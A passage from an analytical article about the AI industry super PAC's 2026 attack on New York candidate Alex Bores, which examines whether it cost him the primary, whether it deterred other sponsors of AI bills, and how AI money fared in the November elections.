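Voters seem to have been inclined to resent such spending. The Information notes that both Bores and Lasher complained on election night about AI money in the race. It also describes how Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, has been steering small sums from the technology industry to fellow Democrats, on the theory that voters won't mind donations smaller than a billionaire would give.

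It is unclear how many votes this lost Bores. Rivals attack the candidate they fear, and the journalist Annie McDonough took the joint attacks on his backers as a sign that he was the front-runner. If the late advertising had badly backfired, Bores should have lost more ground to Lasher between May and the vote than the two points or so that he did. The figures are just as consistent with a smaller backlash, partly offset by the advertisements' benefits. The liability argument is therefore a plausible explanation of why so much money achieved so little, but a weaker explanation of why Bores lost.

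### How much voters cared about AI

All three explanations depend partly on salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in voters' choices. The evidence on voters' views of AI favours Bores. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen more than any other issue. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

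Those are national figures, and voters in the 12th district had heard far more about AI than most Americans. But AARP reported that the district's older voters were most concerned about Social Security and affordability. Bores's volunteers had conflicting impressions of voters' interest in AI. One who raised AI on the street said about nine in ten people were willing to discuss it in depth, while another found that most people who stopped for a long talk wanted to argue about something else.

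Voters who cared about AI still had little reason to prefer Bores on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the same act, and in an interview during the campaign Bores could not name a policy on which they disagreed. If the attack helped Bores, it probably did so more by making him famous and giving him an enemy that Democrats disliked than by winning over people who were voting on AI policy.

### With and without the attack

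People who disagree about the attack are often comparing it with different alternatives. In one, Leading the Future names Bores as its target and the rival network comes to his aid, but Think Big never runs its advertisements. Bores would have kept the publicity and the supporting money without the months of messages about Palantir, and he would probably have done better. In another, Leading the Future ignores him. He would have escaped the advertisements, but he would also have lost most of the national coverage and probably most of the $16 million or more that outside groups spent for him. He seems unlikely to have reached 35 percent that way against a candidate with Lasher's backing.

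The advertisements could have cost Bores votes even if the attack as a whole gained him more than it lost. Calvin and Neyman are discussing the whole attack, and the evidence leans toward their view, though not because of the polling claim that Calvin relies on. It is much less clear whether Bores would have won without the advertisements alone. They would need to have had a four-point effect, which the polls neither establish nor rule out.

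More polling of the same kind would not have helped much, since a sample of 400 has a margin of error larger than the gap between the candidates. Averaging over similar contests isn't possible either. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that this was the only election up to then in which the two AI camps had fought over the same seat. The opposing advertisements reached the same voters in the same weeks, so their effects are mixed together. To separate them, a campaign group would have had to leave some randomly chosen buildings or precincts off its mailing list and compare how they voted with the rest.

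## Did the attack deter other politicians?

Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress and to use his example to deter legislators elsewhere from sponsoring their own AI bills. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that when the group named him as a target in November 2025, it promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who stood in its way.

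### The Fairshake model

The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future had been Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes a person familiar with Fairshake's approach as saying that the network would help politicians who favoured crypto and "tear you apart" if you opposed crypto.

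*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. Many of the advertisements avoided mentioning crypto, and one just called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully". Think Big's advertisements about Palantir similarly attacked the sponsor of an AI law over something other than that law.

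Fairshake has a reputation for making Congress wary of regulating crypto, but the evidence is circumstantial. Piper writes that the spending "probably" made other candidates hesitant, and Transformer says it "likely" persuaded many politicians to go easy on the industry. Congress did begin passing bills that helped crypto companies, but members who already favoured crypto would have voted for those bills without any threat.

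This kind of deterrence depends on what other politicians believe caused a defeat, even if they are wrong. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can't measure how many votes the advertisements moved, but she can see that a super PAC attacked Bores and that he lost. Eric Neyman argued in April that Leading the Future's real strategy was to deter politicians this way. Bores was the underdog, so the network could expect to take credit for his defeat even if the attack had gained him votes. Such a plan could fail because politicians and their advisers have strong reasons to find out what actually loses elections.

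Leading the Future also used its money to reward candidates. In the Texas primaries in March, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann. Both had Trump's endorsement and won without a run-off. Transformer pointed out that easy wins like these looked impressive to anyone who wasn't following Texas politics closely, and served as a warning to candidates who had not yet taken a position on AI. Public First chose closer races, where its money was more likely to affect the result but it could not count on winning most of them.

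### The case that it worked

Bores lost, and other politicians will probably remember the loss longer than the reasons for it. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Politico that advocates of regulation were trying to explain away an embarrassing defeat.

An attack can also deter politicians without changing any votes. Bores faced six months of hostile advertising about his past, and reporters scrutinized it too. Transformer noted in March that he had kept his Palantir stock until January, three months into the campaign. A state legislator with a safe seat might decide that an AI bill isn't worth that kind of scrutiny.

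Neyman wrote in April that his friends in AI policy in Washington thought the strategy was working. His account is secondhand, and he was asking for donations, which gave him a reason to stress the wider stakes. But it is some of the only evidence about what people close to Congress believed before the vote.

Lasher's victory is also consistent with deterrence. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future did not target him. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the network's message was that politicians who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become targets. A cautious legislator could conclude that it is safe to vote for an AI bill but dangerous to write one. That alone could reduce the number of bills, because each one needs a lead sponsor.

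### The case that it backfired

Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby. Bores's supporters had outspent his attackers, so the next sponsor of an AI bill could expect support as well as attacks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians now "don't seem particularly afraid of" it.

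The promise of help has limits, since Bores lost despite that help and Public First can't spend as heavily on every legislator who sponsors a bill. Carson and Calvin also have an interest in telling politicians that the danger has passed, because the threat is weaker if nobody believes it.

Dean Ball, who had been a leading AI adviser in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, had less reason to play down the network's success. After the vote, he wrote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. He thought Lasher could be worse for the industry because Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centres and Bores does not. A moratorium would limit the computing power available to AI companies, while the final RAISE Act mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing.

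Lasher, who won the congressional race that Leading the Future had targeted, also supports AI regulation. In his election-night rebuff to the two AI companies, he spoke of protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment", and Rogelberg reports that he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Piper argued the day before the vote that Fairshake's methods don't work for AI. Most voters pay little attention to crypto, so a crypto super PAC can punish its critics without provoking much reaction. But voters were beginning to care about AI, so an attack by AI investors could draw attention to the policy they wanted to suppress. AI still ranked low among voters' priorities that spring, so Piper's argument was partly a prediction, but the national coverage of Bores fits it.

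### Leading the Future and OpenAI after the attack

If the network wanted to make an example of Bores, it is odd that it did not celebrate his defeat. In its election-night statement, it did not name him and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" for AI. A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like this one. Two days after the primary, the network announced it would spend $600,000 supporting Jay Feely, a Republican House candidate in Arizona.

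Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. By then the act was the milder March version, so endorsing it was a smaller concession than it would have been a year earlier. Even so, the network would find it hard to scare legislators away from a law it had endorsed.

OpenAI had begun to distance itself from outside political groups before the primary. On 1 June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Greg Brockman told staff that he and his wife, Anna, had "no plans to donate more at this time". The couple had given Leading the Future $25 million, and the group had said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman's message became public only in September, according to Stan's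 *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

Carson credits this to pressure from Public First's super PACs, but OpenAI's own employees probably had more to do with it. Transformer describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the network. In his message, Brockman apologised for the distraction the network had caused among staff. Inc. (2026) reports that OpenAI employees gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates who had sponsored state AI bills, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. The attack may therefore have driven away one of Leading the Future's largest donors, although employees also objected more broadly to what they saw as an attempt to block regulation.

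The separation may be less complete than OpenAI suggests. Lehane advised the network when it was being set up, and the head of its advocacy arm told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company ever gave money. Even without Brockman's second gift, the network still held $34 million in cash in late October, which it could use to threaten politicians in a later election.

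### Other sponsors of AI bills

Three other state legislators who had championed AI bills ran for higher office in 2026, and all three won. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had resisted White House pressure over his AI transparency bill and criticised AI super PACs during his campaign. He won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost, Axios reported, and said he would keep working on AI there.

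Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, unseated the Republican congressman Gabe Evans in November. Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Their victories suggest that sponsoring an AI bill did not ruin a politician's prospects. They are weaker evidence about the effect of an attack, because Leading the Future does not appear to have attacked any of these candidates on the scale it attacked Bores. Carson told Politico that he would welcome another such fight, perhaps over Rutinel's seat, but none took place.

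All three had also committed themselves to AI policy before Bores lost. Deterrence would be more likely to show up among legislators who considered a bill and then dropped it, but they would have little reason to say so publicly. The Illinois legislature did pass a frontier-model bill, SB 315, months into the attack on Bores, but OpenAI had endorsed it, so Illinois legislators had less to fear from the industry than Bores did.

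### The November results

AI groups largely stayed out of close general election contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Wins in safe seats are poor evidence of influence because those candidates would almost certainly have won without the money.

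The competitive races are a better test, although some of the spending came in the primaries. The figures below exclude crypto money and come from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Network | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
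| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $0.51 million for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th district | Public First | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $0.96 million for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
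| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | About $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

After the vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But two of the three Republicans it supported in these races also lost, and party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Democrats won control of Congress, and Ricketts was the only Republican to win any of these seven races. Fairshake also spent $13.5 million against his opponent, about fifty times what Public First spent to support him.

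The South Carolina race is the clearest sign that AI money itself had become a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. Andrews won by more than four points in a normally safe Republican state. But Graham had openly supported data centres, so the nickname might have hurt her even without the industry's money. If politicians learned anything from her defeat, it was probably to be careful about accepting AI money.

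Some accounts of the midterms combined AI and crypto groups, which makes the AI industry's losses look larger. In White's tally from the morning after the election, $74.7 million was spent on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped unseat two years earlier, won that race.

His return weakened the precedent Leading the Future had followed. In 2026, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress had depended largely on lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

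### Other reasons for bolder AI politics

Politicians had reasons unrelated to Bores to challenge AI companies in 2026. The most obvious was anger over data centres. Seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their own community, according to a Gallup poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

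Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown defeated, is an example of this change. He welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require. Opposing data centres did not guarantee victory, though. In Utah's June primaries, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee campaigned against Representative Blake Moore over a proposed data centre and lost.

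Fear of losing work to AI also pushed candidates to take a position. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told The Information after the New York primary that every candidate "from city council to president" would have to explain how they would stop AI from replacing people.

Politicians who proposed safety rules for frontier models also no longer faced a united industry. When Leading the Future first named Bores as a target, the Trump administration and the top AI companies largely agreed that there should be as few rules as possible. By June, Politico reported, the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI supported stronger state laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

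It is hard to tell whether the attack on Bores made other politicians bolder, because so many other things were also encouraging them. Carson thinks it helped by making AI safety a more prominent issue, which is plausible given the publicity it attracted. There is stronger evidence that the attack failed as a lasting warning. It may have frightened some legislators in the spring, but by November the network had not repeated it, other sponsors of AI bills had won, and voters were giving politicians a reason to take on the industry.

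### Who Decides

Bores returned to AI politics less than three months after losing. On 15 September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had already raised $10 million and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026).

Bores said he did not have the resources to outspend Leading the Future. Who Decides plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations that are already active there and trusted by Democrats. It aims to help them develop their own AI policies and agree on what Bores calls "a shared floor of an agenda". Fifty-five organisations with different concerns backed the RAISE Act, and the new group would try to build a similar but larger coalition.

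According to Bores, seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress did so in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, which suggests that events inside the AI companies were driving much of the interest. A private conversation with Bores carries little risk for a politician, and he benefits from publicizing the demand for his advice. Still, politicians who thought his defeat had made the subject dangerous would have had little reason to call. All the politicians who had contacted him by then were Democrats, though Bores said he was willing to work with anyone.
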